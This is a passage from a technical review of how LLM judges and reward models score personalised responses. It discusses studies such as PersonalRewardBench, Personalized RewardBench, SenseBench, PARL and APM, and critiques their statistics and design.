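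A more serious problem is that GPT-4 can be confident when it knows very little about the user. When Dong and colleagues removed everything from the profile except religion, GPT-4 was still confident in 92 PRISM cases and right in 88% of them. Yet their prompt reserves certainties above 80 for "direct and explicit evidence" in the user profile, and a person's religion can hardly provide that for 92 assorted questions to a chatbot. Dong and colleagues conclude that in many PRISM pairs one response is so much better that the choice is obvious for any user.

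That makes the filter much less attractive for personalisation research. It probably keeps many pairs on which Ana and Ben would agree and discards many on which they would differ, so a system could do well on the remaining pairs just by writing better answers for everyone.

The OpinionQA results are more encouraging because GPT-4's certainty did depend on what it knew about the person. With only religion in the profile, the number of confident verdicts fell from 480 to 10, and 4 of the 10 were right. This may be because poll answers don't differ in general quality, so GPT-4 couldn't use quality to identify the right one.

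The same threshold also has very different effects on different models. Llama 3 70B was confident in 758 of 998 PRISM cases, but agreement on those was only 75.3%. Command R+ was confident in 2 of 3,015 OpinionQA cases, while GPT-3.5 was confident in nearly all 3,015 and was slightly less accurate when confident than when not. Anyone who uses this method has to choose a new threshold for each judge, using cases where the user's real choice is known.

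Dong and colleagues also report that confident LLM judges outperform confident people. On the 300 shared items, GPT-4 was right in 38 of its 48 confident cases (79.2%), and the outside raters were right in 30 of their 42 (71.4%). With so few cases, the 8-point gap could easily be due to chance, and the two groups of items weren't the same.

### Showing the judge one person's earlier judgments

If demographics give a judge too little information, it might learn more from seeing how a person has judged before, and why. In a study presented at SIGDIAL 2026, a dialogue research conference, He and colleagues tested this idea. They had 32 professional annotators compare pairs of responses from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, choosing A, B or neutral for each pair. Some annotators judged helpfulness, others harmlessness, and ten judged both, so each task had 21 annotators, each with 100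 judgments.

The study uses general chat, and its annotators rated answers to other people's conversations. It therefore tests whether a judge can imitate a particular rater, which is related to but different from predicting what users want for themselves.

After each batch of judgments, the annotators watched a replay of their own screen and explained their decisions aloud. In each prompt, He and colleagues then included one, two, four or eight of an annotator's earlier judgments. Some prompts also included the annotator's explanations, a record of their clicks, scrolling and pauses, or both. Combining these options with four judge models gave 64 set-ups, which they tested on 60 other judgments by the same person.

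The judge first decided whether the annotator would have a preference and, if so, which response they would prefer. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four models and the different numbers of examples. Guessing gives 33.3%.

| What the judge saw of the annotator | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Judgments | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Judgments and explanations | 50.5% | 53.7% |
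| Judgments and screen activity | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| All three | 46.9% | 51.0% |

Explanations helped most, although their advantage over judgments alone was statistically significant only for helpfulness. Screen activity made scoring worse. Where somebody scrolled or paused is only loosely related to what they valued, and the raw log adds a lot of text for the judge to read.

The best set-up that He and colleagues recommend gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet eight example judgments with their explanations. It reached 58.1% on harmlessness and 55.8% on helpfulness, 9.9 and 5.8 points above the same model with no examples. But these are among the best results from 64 set-ups, so luck probably accounts for some of the gain. After correcting for the number of comparisons, only three set-ups on harmlessness and none on helpfulness were significantly better than the same model without examples.

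A control experiment gives better evidence that the judge learned something about the individual. When He and colleagues gave the judge examples from other annotators instead of the target annotator, its average accuracy was 2.8 points lower on harmlessness and 4.4 points lower on helpfulness. On harmlessness, one example from the right person gave no advantage, but eight gave about 4 points. In the 20% to 23% of cases where an annotator disagreed with the majority, the judge predicted that person's exact answer about 36% of the time. A prediction based on the group's view could not have matched any of these answers.

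Still, the cruder method of always predicting an annotator's most frequent answer did about as well. It was 1.9 points better than the average set-up on harmlessness and 4.2 points worse on helpfulness, and neither difference was significant. The main reason is probably the neutral option. Annotators chose it in 43.9% of harmlessness judgments and 31.1% of helpfulness judgments, while the judges without examples chose it in 4% or fewer. He and colleagues also balanced the examples between neutral and other answers where they could, so the judge couldn't see how often a given annotator stayed neutral, while the cruder method had that information. An easy next step would be to tell the judge how often each person picks neutral.

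Explanations also take a lot of time. A judgment took just under a minute, and explaining it took about five more. At that rate, eight explained judgments would take Ana around 45 minutes, which is more than most users would spend. Accuracy levelled off after four examples, so half that time might be enough.

### Rubrics learned from a user's writing

PARL, a method from Qiu and colleagues, turns texts the user has already written into a list of rules for the judge, without asking the user for anything. The list for one film reviewer includes casual language with frequent contractions, loose run-on sentences, and more interest in entertainment value than in cinematography.

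A model with 8 billion parameters, Qwen3 8B, reads part of the user's history and proposes ten rules. A check then removes rules that the user's own past texts don't satisfy. In training, the model earns a higher reward when another text by the same user satisfies the rules better than several AI imitations do. If S(y) is the average score of text y across the rules, the central part of the reward is a product over all the imitations y′:

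Γ = ∏ σ(κ · (S(user's text) − S(y′)))

Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model, and κ controls how sharply it rises. Because the terms are multiplied, one convincing imitation is enough to lower the reward. The model therefore has to find rules that separate the user from every imitation.

This comparison was essential. When Qiu and colleagues rewarded the model only for rules that the user's text satisfied, it wrote rules so loose that nearly every Amazon review passed, regardless of which person or model had written it.

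The tests of the full method used Amazon reviews, Reddit posts and news headlines. A larger model, Qwen3 235B, checked each text against the user's rules, and a text passed only if it satisfied all of them. The table gives the share of texts that passed under the PARL-A version.

| Text | Amazon reviews | Reddit posts | News headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 93.1% | 84.8% | 83.2% |
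| Best AI imitation | 90.5% | 77.0% | 81.4% |
| AI text with no personalisation | 27.2% | 21.9% | 33.1% |

The rules easily catch generic text, but they barely distinguish the user's own text from a good imitation, except on Reddit. Rules from untrained models did worse. Those from the original Qwen3 8B passed the best imitation more often than the user's own text on both Reddit posts and headlines. They also covered only 49% to 75% of users, because the rest had no usable rules left, whereas PARL-A covered at least 99%.

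Qiu and colleagues also gave the 235B model the user's history directly and asked it to rate each text from 1 to 5, with no rules. It did reasonably well on Amazon reviews, but on Reddit it rated some AI text above the user's own writing, and on headlines its scores followed no clear pattern. A judge given more information about the user may still not use it well.

PARL's rules describe how someone writes, so they have the same weakness as ROUGE when the task is to answer Ana's question. The main tests also compare each user only with AI systems, not with other people. A rule about run-on sentences may work because this reviewer writes them or because language models rarely do. Testing each user's rules on other users' texts would help distinguish these explanations.

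### The judge's own taste

When the prompt doesn't settle what the user wants, the judge still has to choose a response, and it may fall back on its own priorities. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured those priorities in 21 LLM judges. It used general preference and benchmark pairs with no user profiles, so its results show what a judge favours when it has no information about a particular user.

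For each of 50,013 response pairs, every judge picked an overall winner. In separate prompts, it also said which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, detail or factual accuracy. Cao and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression for each judge to predict its overall choices from its attribute answers. The fitted weights estimate how much each attribute counts for that judge, but they don't show how the model reaches its decision internally.

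Judges often agreed on how two responses differed but chose different winners. In one pair about home workouts, all 19 judges in the analysis found response B more specific, and all 18 with a consistent answer found response A more insightful, but the 19 judges split 8 to 11 on which was better. When two judges disagreed about the winner of a pair, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons on average. This average excludes two judges with severe position bias and any answer that changed with the order of the responses.

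Judges also disagree more than the average suggests on some of the attributes that matter most. When two judges picked different winners, they agreed on which response was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time, and on which had the more correct final answer 66.0% of the time. Different priorities therefore explain only some of their disagreement over the winner.

Each judge's priorities were stable but differed from those of other judges. Weights from two halves of the same judge's data correlated at 0.91 or higher, while weights from different judges correlated at 0.61 on average. Even models from the same family differed. Gemma 4 31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and Gemma 3 27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

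A user rubric that lists what Ana wants doesn't specify how the judge should weigh one item against another. Cao and colleagues tested two ways of using the same six attributes. In one, they listed the attributes in the prompt as criteria. In the other, they used labelled data to fit new weights to the judge's answers about each attribute. Fitting the weights gave higher agreement with the labels for three of four judges and 0.07 points lower agreement for the fourth. With all 87 attributes, it raised average agreement across the 21 judges from 66.5% to 72.0%.

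In principle, a researcher could fit separate weights for Ana, so that ease and speed counted for more than thoroughness. Cao and colleagues fitted weights to whole datasets, not to individuals, and fitting them to one person would be difficult because of the number of labels needed. With 32 labels per dataset, two of the four judges they tested were slightly less accurate than before, and it took 128 for all four to improve. A new PRISM user typically supplies far fewer. Weights for one person would probably have to cover far fewer attributes, or start from weights fitted to many other users, as PAL and LoRe do for reward models.

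## Reward models and judges tested on the same data

Reward models and LLM judges both have difficulty judging individual taste, and it isn't obvious which does worse. Four studies tested both on the same response pairs and counted how often each picked the labelled winner. Ryan and colleagues used PersonalRewardBench, and Ma and colleagues used Personalized RewardBench. Li and colleagues also tested PersRM-R1, their own reward model for recognising an author's style. *SenseJudge*, by a different group (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), used SenseBench, a set of prompts from real conversations with a chatbot.

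| Test | What the labels record | Scalar reward models without user information | Judges without user information | Judges with user information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalRewardBench, Chatbot Arena part | The user's own choice | 71.5% | 56.7% | 62.0% |
| PersonalRewardBench, PRISM part | The user's own choice | 63.5% | 54.4% | 57.8% |
| Personalized RewardBench | Fit to a user rubric | 54.4–70.9% | 67.7–74.6% | 98.5% |
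| PersRM-R1's news articles | Match with an author's style | 65.3–67.8% | – | 73.9–94.3% |
| SenseBench | The choices of three annotators | 58.2–64.7% | 53.0–66.9% | 67.9–72.8% |

The PersonalRewardBench figures all come from Llama 3.3 70B, used both as the judge and as the base of the reward model. The 98.5% is for one judge, Gemini 3 Flash, and the remaining figures are ranges across several models.

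The reward model clearly outperforms the judges on PersonalRewardBench, and the judges clearly outperform it on author style. On the other two sets, the scorers are much closer until the judge is given information about the user. The results may differ because reward models benefit from training on labels from the same population as the test, while judges benefit from explicit criteria. But the researchers also chose the pairs differently and gave the scorers different information, which accounts for a good part of the disagreement.

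### PersonalRewardBench and real choices

The best judges in Ryan and colleagues' main comparison used SynthesizeMe, a method that turns a user's earlier choices into a prompt. If a user has labelled ten pairs, for example, the first five provide material for the prompt, the next two are used to check it, and the last three are the test.

A language model starts by reading some of the first five pairs, guessing which response Ana chose in each and explaining why. It has no information about her yet, so the explanations are speculation, and the method discards any that led to a wrong guess. The method repeats this ten times with different random subsets and keeps the explanations that best predict her choices in the two checking pairs. The model uses these to write a persona, perhaps describing Ana as someone who is short of time and likes quick results. The model then goes through her choices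 again with the persona in the prompt. After another ten attempts, the method keeps the earlier pairs that work best as examples. The judge receives both the persona and the examples.

The checking step is weak for many users. The median Arena user in PersonalRewardBench has only seven pairs, which leaves one or two for checking. With so few pairs, several of the ten attempts will often tie, so which one the method keeps depends largely on chance.

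With Llama 3.3 70B, SynthesizeMe raised accuracy from 56.7% to 62.0% on the Arena data and from 54.4% to 57.8% on PRISM. The gains seem to come from the examples. On the Arena data, examples alone also reached 62.0%, while a persona alone scored 53.7%, below the plain judge's 56.7%. On PRISM, examples alone produced the 57.8%, and adding a persona lowered accuracy to 57.0%.

Ryan and colleagues also checked the personas against PRISM users' own descriptions of what they wanted from a language model. GPT-4o-mini rated the persona a strong match for the right user in 56.1% of cases, and for a randomly chosen user in 46% to 47%. Most of the personas' content could therefore describe other users.

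The fine-tuned reward model scored 71.5% on the Arena data and 63.5% on PRISM without personalisation. Its lead over the best SynthesizeMe prompt is unlikely to be due to chance, even on the much smaller Arena set. Adding personas to the reward model raised its scores by less than a point, well within the margin of error. However, the comparison disadvantages the judges in two ways.

One disadvantage comes from how Ryan and colleagues selected the pairs. To find questions on which reasonable users might differ, they ran five LLM judges, including Llama 3.3 70B, on every pair in both orders and removed the pairs on which all five agreed.

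Suppose one of the five judges is right on 70 of 100 pairs. All five are right on 50 pairs and all five are wrong on 10, so the filter removes these 60. The judge was right on 20 of the remaining 40, so filtering alone lowers its accuracy from 70% to 50%. A reward model that was also right on 70 pairs, but whose mistakes were unrelated to the judges', would still score about 70%. Real reward models share some mistakes with judges, so their accuracy would also fall, but probably by less.

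The actual drop seems to have been large. Ryan and colleagues also tried the demographic prompt that Dong and colleagues wrote for PRISM, and Llama 3.3 70B matched users' choices 53.9% of the time. In Dong and colleagues' own study, which had no such filter, the older Llama 3 70B matched them 72.2% of the time. The two studies also differed in other ways in how they chose their pairs, but the filter is the most obvious reason for the 18-point gap.

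The judge was also at a disadvantage because it had at most a handful of choices from one person, while Ryan and colleagues trained the reward model on everything in the two sources except the test users' final choices. The reward model had about 23,000 training examples from Arena and 43,500 from PRISM, including earlier choices by the test users. It could learn what Arena voters tend to like, such as a certain length or layout.

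Judges not used in the filter did better on the Arena data. With no user information, Qwen3 8B scored 61.4%, ahead of Llama 3.3 70B, which is much larger but older. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best judge, reached 68.1%, close enough to the reward model's score that the difference could be chance. SynthesizeMe lowered Gemini's score to 66.4%. Ryan and colleagues suggest that Google may have tuned Gemini on the Arena data, which is public. If so, training on this data helps explain both Gemini's score and the reward model's.

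On PRISM, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 56.5%. The best judge was GPT-4o-mini with SynthesizeMe, at 58.9%, and the best reward model without personalisation scored 64.3%. All these judges are more than a year old, so the gap between judges and reward models may have changed.

### Personalized RewardBench and rubrics

Ma and colleagues took 2,830 questions from LaMP-QA, each from a different user and each with a rubric, and had Gemini 3 Flash write two responses of up to 100 words to each question. Both prompts included the question, ten of the user's earlier posts and the same rubric items. The prompt for the chosen response listed the items as things the user expects to see. The prompt for the rejected response listed them as things the user doesn't expect, and told the model to avoid them.

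In one pair, a student who is bored with their PhD asks whether to tell their supervisor. The rubric includes communication with the supervisor and the effect on productivity. The chosen response recommends an open conversation and suggests what the student could propose. The rejected one advises moving the research towards a more exciting discipline and doesn't mention talking to the supervisor.

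Five annotators then rated every response, and a final checker had the unsatisfactory ones rewritten. On a scale from 1 to 5, the chosen responses averaged between 4.8 and 4.9 for meeting the rubric, and the rejected ones between 1.4 and 1.5. A scorer would usually face a much narrower gap. A chatbot with no information about Ana might still suggest a piece that works on a small keyboard, but these rejected responses were written to avoid what the user wanted.

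The table shows accuracy for some of the scorers. Only the last row includes any information about the user.

| Scorer | Type | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 1.8B | Scalar reward model | 48.5% | 59.0% | 55.8% |
| Skywork 8B | Scalar reward model | 66.6% | 67.0% | 71.9% |
| InternLM2 7B | Scalar reward model | 66.0% | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| R3 14B | Generative reward model | 66.9% | 70.1% | 71.9% |
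| GPT-5.1 | LLM judge | 65.5% | 70.9% | 66.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | LLM judge | 67.3% | 70.7% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | LLM judge | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash with the true rubric | LLM judge | 97.8% | 99.1% | 98.6% |

A scorer can score above 50% here without information about the user, because some rubric items are things that almost anybody would want. On this shared part of the task, InternLM2 7B, a small reward model, averaged 70.9%. That was slightly higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (70.5%) and clearly higher than GPT-5.1 (67.7%), both far larger general-purpose models. The only judge that scored higher was Gemini 3 Flash, which had written the responses.

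Gemini wrote both responses in every pair, so simple self-preference would help both equally and can't explain its lead. But it might still have an advantage over other judges. The labels depend on how Gemini interpreted a rubric item and how it avoided one, and the same model may detect those differences more easily. A response written under an instruction to leave things out may also be recognisably evasive. Neither effect would show up in the human ratings, which measured whether the responses met the rubric and how good they were in general.

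Ma and colleagues looked for stylistic cues that give away the chosen response. They found that the two responses in a pair share many words, but the chosen one overlaps with the rubric 1.6 to 1.8 times as much as the rejected one. Simple classifiers trained on style alone picked the chosen response in 61% to 65% of cases, and one of them used only the frequencies of common function words such as "the" and "of". This accuracy isn't far below that of many of the reward models, though Ma and colleagues treat it as reassuring.

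Finally, Ma and colleagues had Qwen2.5 32B paraphrase every response, and the accuracy of six scalar reward models changed by no more than 2.1 points. This is better evidence that reward models don't depend on exact wording. However, the starting accuracies don't match the main results. Skywork 8B, for example, starts at 62.0% instead of 68.5%, and they don't explain the difference. They also didn't repeat the experiment with Gemini, the scorer that a giveaway would be most likely to help.

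Because one model wrote all the responses, the set also can't be used to test whether a scorer favours some model families over others. Accuracies measured on it may not carry over to responses from other models.

### Rubrics help where raw profiles don't

Gemini's average rose from 74.6% to 98.5% when it received the true rubric along with the user's profile. Ma and colleagues conclude that the labels are consistent and that scorers fail because they can't work out what the user wants. The first conclusion is convincing, but the second is less so, because Gemini was also given the rubric as its instruction when it wrote both responses. The task therefore becomes checking which response followed the rubric. A near-perfect score doesn't show that Gemini could choose correctly between two ordinary responses for Ana, who might care about something she never wrote down.

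A scorer rarely has the true rubric, so Ma and colleagues tried two substitutes. One of them, putting the user's earlier posts directly into the prompt, gave lower accuracy than providing no user information. They attribute this to training, where reward models normally see only a question and a response. Another cause may be that posts about other questions contain much that is irrelevant to the current one.

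The other substitute was a separate model that reads the posts and the question and writes a likely rubric. Ma and colleagues trained it on LaMP-QA questions whose true rubrics they had. With its rubrics, accuracy returned to the level without user information and often exceeded it, but stayed far below Gemini's accuracy with the true rubric.

Suppose Ana once asked a forum how to fit exercise around a full-time job. A scorer given this post has to infer that she may also be short of time for the piano. A rubric that includes "fits into a few minutes a day" supplies that inference. But the inference could be wrong, and the scorer would then confidently apply a false criterion.

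### Author style and SenseBench

The worst result for scalar reward models appears to come from PersRM-R1's test. On news articles, the three that Li and colleagues tested scored between 65.3% and 67.8%. General-purpose models with a suitable prompt scored 77.6% (Qwen2.5 7B), 86.4% (Qwen2.5 32B) and 94.3% (Llama 3.1 70B). PersRM-R1 scored 93.8%, about the same as Llama.

However, the scorers probably weren't given the same information. The task is to decide which of two texts better matches a sample of an author's writing. Li and colleagues describe the scalar models' input as a query and one response, and don't mention the sample. Without the sample, a scorer has no information about which author to match. It could still score above 50%, because some of the wrong responses are loosely related text from a language model. If the scalar models weren't given the sample, the result shows only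 that the sample is necessary.

The test is also small. The standard set has 334 pairs from five authors, and only three of them wrote the news articles. A scorer could do well simply because those three have distinctive styles.

SenseBench gives a fairer comparison between scorers that are given no information about the user. It consists of 1,000 pairs of responses, drawn equally from eight kinds of task including maths, coding, translation and role-play. Twelve language models wrote the responses, and three annotators each labelled all the pairs. The annotators judged responses to other people's prompts, so the labels record the annotators' tastes rather than those of the users who wrote the prompts.

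Without any information about the annotators, the best reward model scored 64.7% and GPT-4o scored 64.0%, which is no real difference. The judges DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 14B scored slightly higher, at 66.6% and 66.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 53.0%, which may be partly because Li and colleagues counted a verdict as correct only if it contained an exact phrase. AutoJ, a model trained specifically to judge, scored 36.4% on translation. Random guessing would score about 50%, so some of its verdicts were probably in the wrong format. Scalar reward models can't lose points this way because they always output a number.

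The SenseJudge method gives the judge explicit preferences. For each kind of task, DeepSeek-R1 reads ten pairs of responses labelled by an annotator and writes a statement for each pair about why somebody might prefer the chosen response. The judge scores the same ten pairs under each statement. The method then searches every combination of statements for the one whose majority vote best matches the annotator's labels. On a new pair, the judge gives one verdict for each statement in that combination, and the majority decides.

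This raised the accuracy of four judges by 5.9 to 8.8 points, and all four then scored higher than every reward model. Fewer position reversals explain only part of the gain. Llama 3.1 8B picked the same response in both orders for 60.4% of pairs before and 68.2% after. A judge that reverses on a pair is right in exactly one of the two orders, so if all the verdicts were readable, Llama's accuracy on the pairs where it didn't reverse rose from about 67% to 76%.

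The gain may not come from personalisation. Llama 3.1 8B improved by 11.9 points on maths and Qwen2.5 72B by 9.6, although taste should matter less in maths than in most other tasks. The statements may contain advice that is useful for judging anybody's maths answers, and majority voting alone can improve a judge. Giving the judge statements from a different annotator, as He and colleagues did with examples, would help show how much of the gain comes from personalisation. The reward models received no statements, so the final comparison is between scorers with different information.

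### Testing the explanation

Most of these results fit the idea that reward models benefit from training on labels from the population they are tested on. They clearly beat judges only once, after training on tens of thousands of choices from the same sources as the test. SenseBench and Personalized RewardBench used ready-made reward models trained on other data, and the best of these only matched most judges.

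Labels from the right population are not enough if there are only a few of them. PersonalRewardBench includes results for three personalised reward models, GPO, VPL and PAL, which scored between 54% and 61%, no better than judges of the time. These models need several earlier choices from each user, so they apparently learned from the filtered data alone, which has 23 training users for Arena and 280 for PRISM.

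Ma and colleagues tested the idea more directly in one experiment. They trained reward models on the Arena part of PersonalRewardBench and tested them on Personalized RewardBench, which has different users and a different kind of label. If the population were decisive, these models should do badly. The 8B version of an ordinary Bradley-Terry model did, averaging 59.2%, but the 3B version averaged 70.4%, about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the best ready-made reward model.

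Two versions of one method differ by 11 points, which makes it hard to draw a conclusion. Ma and colleagues' appendix also suggests that even the versions labelled as having no profile received some context about the user. Still, the 3B result shows that a reward model trained on one population can do well on another, at least when general quality is enough to decide many of the pairs.

There is stronger evidence that judges benefit from explicit criteria when those criteria apply to the question. The true rubric helped Gemini enormously, and SenseJudge's statements, which are specific to a kind of task, made a moderate difference. General personas didn't help Llama 3.3 70B, and demographics didn't help it on PRISM.

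But judges can also benefit from labels, and reward models from criteria. SynthesizeMe's gain came from labelled examples, and SenseJudge derives its statements from labels. When Ma and colleagues gave their inferred rubrics to reward models as well, the reward models also recovered what they had lost with raw profiles. The model that inferred those rubrics had learned from other users of the same forums. Much of the difference between reward models and judges in these tests therefore comes from what each had learned or been told.

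A better test would also give the true rubric to scalar reward models and to a judge that hadn't written the responses. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 also reached 98% and InternLM2 7B stayed near 71%, that would be good evidence that judges use criteria better than scalar reward models do.

### Whether they rank methods alike

Researchers often care more about which personalisation method works best than about individual pairs. *Persona-judge* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 versions of such methods with both reward models and GPT-4. Its own method has a language model draft a few tokens under one preference and then accept or reject them under another. The scores covered two general qualities, helpfulness and harmlessness, so they don't show how well any method suited a particular user.

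For each quality, Zhang and colleagues reported each method's average reward from two open-source reward models, one of which is ArmoRM. They also reported how often GPT-4 preferred each method's responses. The table gives Spearman correlations calculated from those scores. Comparisons with ArmoRM cover 11 methods because one method has no ArmoRM score.

| Scorers compared | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
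|---|---|---|
| Second reward model and GPT-4 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| ArmoRM and GPT-4 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| ArmoRM and second reward model | 0.67 | 0.11 |

Some of the disagreements would change a researcher's conclusion. The second reward model gave Personalized Soups, a method that merges models trained for different preferences, a helpfulness score of −0.72, while every other method scored at least 0.87. But GPT-4 preferred Personalized Soups' responses 72% of the time, tying it for fourth place.

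Some of this is probably noise. All of GPT-4's percentages are even numbers, which suggests only 50 comparisons per method. With 50 comparisons, a figure near 70% would have a margin of error of about 13 points. There are also so few methods that none of the correlations with GPT-4 is statistically significant.

The two reward models also disagreed with each other. On harmlessness, ArmoRM's ranking was closer to GPT-4's than to the other reward model's, so replacing one reward model with another could change the order of the methods as much as switching to a judge.

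## Whether a score reflects fit to the user or general quality

Even when scorers agree that one personalisation method beats another, the winning method may simply write better responses in general. Suppose two chatbots that know nothing about Ana answer her piano question, one clearly and the other confusingly. A judge asked how well each response suits Ana will probably score the clear one higher. That is reasonable, because a confusing answer suits nobody, but a researcher would be wrong to treat the higher score as evidence that the chatbot adapted to her.

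### Personalisation scores without any user information

Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, measured how large this effect can be. They had Qwen3.5 27B and the much smaller Qwen3.5 0.8B answer 100 prompts from UltraChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, with no information about any user. They also had the larger model answer the prompts when told to write as if it knew the user well and, separately, when told to write warmly.

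The judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It scored each response for general quality and then for personalisation in three ways: with no profile, with a random list of traits, and with an invented persona.

| Response | General quality | Personalisation, no profile | Personalisation, random traits | Personalisation, invented persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 8.06 | 1.90 | 4.87 | 0.81 |
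| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 4.98 | 1.55 | 3.41 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, pretending to know the user | 6.46 | 8.89 | 5.48 | 1.78 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, writing warmly | 7.62 | 3.92 | 5.56 | 1.10 |

Averages below 1 shouldn't be possible on a scale that supposedly runs from 1 to 10, so the last column is useful only for comparing rows.

The smaller model's personalisation scores were 16% to 30% lower than the larger model's, although neither model had anything to personalise with. (Spohn and colleagues write that the larger model scored 16% to 30% higher, but measured from the smaller model's scores, its lead is 19% to 43%.)

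When the judge had no user profile, pretending to know the user raised the score from 1.90 to 8.89, even though general quality fell. The judge was therefore rewarding a familiar tone. This isn't very surprising, because a judge without a profile can't check whether the familiarity is justified. The scores with random traits are more worrying, because researchers usually give the judge a profile. Pretending to know the user still raised these scores by 12.5%, and warmth raised them by 14.3%.

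### How APM cancels the judge's bias

Spohn and colleagues propose a remedy, a benchmark called Arbitrary Preference Mapping (APM). Its judge rates each response on ten separate principles of style, such as how elaborate, casual or persuasive it is, and never on overall fit. The benchmark randomly determines which simulated users want each principle and which want the opposite.

In the simplest version, the judge gives a response a score s from 1 to 10 for a principle. If the user wants that principle, the response keeps the score s. If the user wants the opposite, it gets 11 − s. When both cases are equally likely and the response doesn't depend on the user, its average score is

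½ · s + ½ · (11 − s) = 5.5

The s cancels out, so the average is 5.5 however biased the judge is. Suppose Ben wants an elaborate response and Ana wants a plain one. The judge gives a long response 9 because it is elaborate and gives a short one 3.

| What the chatbot does | Ben's score | Ana's score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends both the long response | 9 | 11 − 9 = 2 | 5.5 |
| Sends both the long response, and the judge adds an undeserved point | 10 | 11 − 10 = 1 | 5.5 |
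| Sends Ben the long one and Ana the short one | 9 | 11 − 3 = 8 | 8.5 |
| Sends Ben the short one and Ana the long one | 3 | 11 − 9 = 2 | 2.5 |

A chatbot can get an average other than 5.5 only if it gives the two users different responses. When Spohn and colleagues applied this scoring to their earlier experiment, all four kinds of response scored between 5.40 and 5.52, including the kind written as if the chatbot knew the user.

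In the full benchmark, each simulated user also has a way of writing, such as enthusiastic or anxious, and a random table C links these traits to preferences. Enthusiastic writers might want persuasive responses in one run and the opposite in the next. The chatbot therefore can't rely on stereotypes about enthusiastic people and has to learn the link from feedback on other users.

The reward is the sum of Cⱼᵢ · aᵢ · Jⱼ over all traits and principles, where aᵢ is the user's value for trait i, Jⱼ is the judge's score for principle j, and Cⱼᵢ is the coefficient for that trait and principle. The entries of C average zero and are independent of the user, the prompt and any response written without the user's history. For such a response, the expected value of each term is therefore E[Cⱼᵢ] · E[aᵢ · Jⱼ] = 0, so the baseline here is 0 instead of 5.5.

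This protects the baseline, but a poor judge can still hide real personalisation. If the judge also gave the short response a 9, Ana's score would fall to 2 and the average would return to 5.5. Spohn and colleagues therefore had each candidate judge rate how well a response followed a principle and, separately, how well the response avoided it. A consistent judge's two scores should add up to about 11, and gpt-oss-120b was among the most consistent.

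The best method tested reads two of a user's prompts, predicts one style preference and adds a matching instruction to the chatbot's prompt. With Qwen3.5 27B, its responses beat the unpersonalised ones for 64% of users, excluding ties. Even when the instruction used the user's true main preference, the figure was only 74%, partly because many questions leave little room for style.

APM achieves its neutral baseline by making preferences arbitrary, but real preferences aren't arbitrary, and users have many of them in common. Nearly everyone who asks about the piano wants a clear answer, for example, and APM excludes such shared preferences by design. It also covers only style, and its users are simulated. The same model, gpt-oss-120b, writes their prompts and judges the responses. A good APM score shows that a system can learn a preference from a user's writing, but not that a real user would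 be happier with the result.

### Good general advice in user rubrics

The better scorers reach 70% to 75% on Personalized RewardBench without a user profile. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between user rubrics and general good practice. For example, most people would advise any bored PhD student to talk to their supervisor.

A simple calculation shows roughly how large the overlap might be. Suppose a scorer can judge a share g of the pairs correctly from general good practice alone, and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is then g + (1 − g)/2. An accuracy of 70% means that g is 40%, and 75% means that it is 50%, so a scorer in this range could judge up to half the pairs correctly without knowing anything about the user.

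The human ratings also suggest that general quality helps to identify the chosen response. Annotators rated the rejected responses 0.27 to 0.67 points lower on five-point scales for factual accuracy, relevance and helpfulness too, although Ma and colleagues say that the two responses in a pair differ only in personal fit. The rating process may explain some of this difference, since the same annotators also rated how well each response met the rubric.

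Style is another possible shortcut. Ma and colleagues' style-only classifiers used crude cues, such as length, punctuation and common function words, and were right in 61% to 65% of cases. By the same calculation, style alone could decide roughly 23% to 30% of the pairs. However, unlike ready-made reward models, these classifiers had trained on other pairs from the same test set, so their accuracy shows that the cues exist but not that a reward model uses them.

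Paraphrasing the responses barely changed reward models' accuracy, but this test can't rule out a preference for general quality, because a helpful response is still helpful when paraphrased. Ma and colleagues also don't report how well the style classifiers do on the paraphrased responses, which would show whether paraphrasing had removed the style cues.

### General quality isn't neutral

A scorer that measures general quality instead of fit to the user may still not treat all users alike, because the qualities a reward model has learned to score highly can include opinions and stereotypes. Two studies examined this in reward models, though neither used personalised responses.

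*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compares the opinions that seven open reward models favour with the answers of real people from 60 demographic groups. Each model scored every possible answer to each poll question in OpinionQA, and Elle converted the scores for each question into shares that add up to 100% before comparing them with the groups' answers.

How closely a reward model matched people overall depended mostly on the model. On PRISM, the match with all participants ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect. But the models tended to match the same groups best, and the rankings of groups in OpinionQA had an average correlation of 0.67 between models. They most closely matched people from the American South with less formal education. Naming the user's group in the prompt made little difference, and most models matched the group better without it.

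Elle collected most of the data behind these results in 2024, so the models are old. The shares also depend on the scale of each model's rewards, which is arbitrary. If a model's rewards barely differed, every answer would get nearly the same share, and the model would look closest to whichever group was most divided. Some of the agreement between models may therefore reflect how divided the groups are rather than what they believe.

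*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested 24 models with published scores on RewardBench, a standard test of chat, reasoning and safety. Each model chose between a stereotypical sentence and one that went against the stereotype. Models with higher RewardBench scores avoided racial and religious stereotypes more often, with correlations of 0.56 and 0.52, although this was mostly a difference between model families. For gender the correlation was −0.37, which could be chance. On a separate test that changes only the pronouns in a sentence, RewardBench scores were almost unrelated to the size of gender bias, with a correlation of −0.09.

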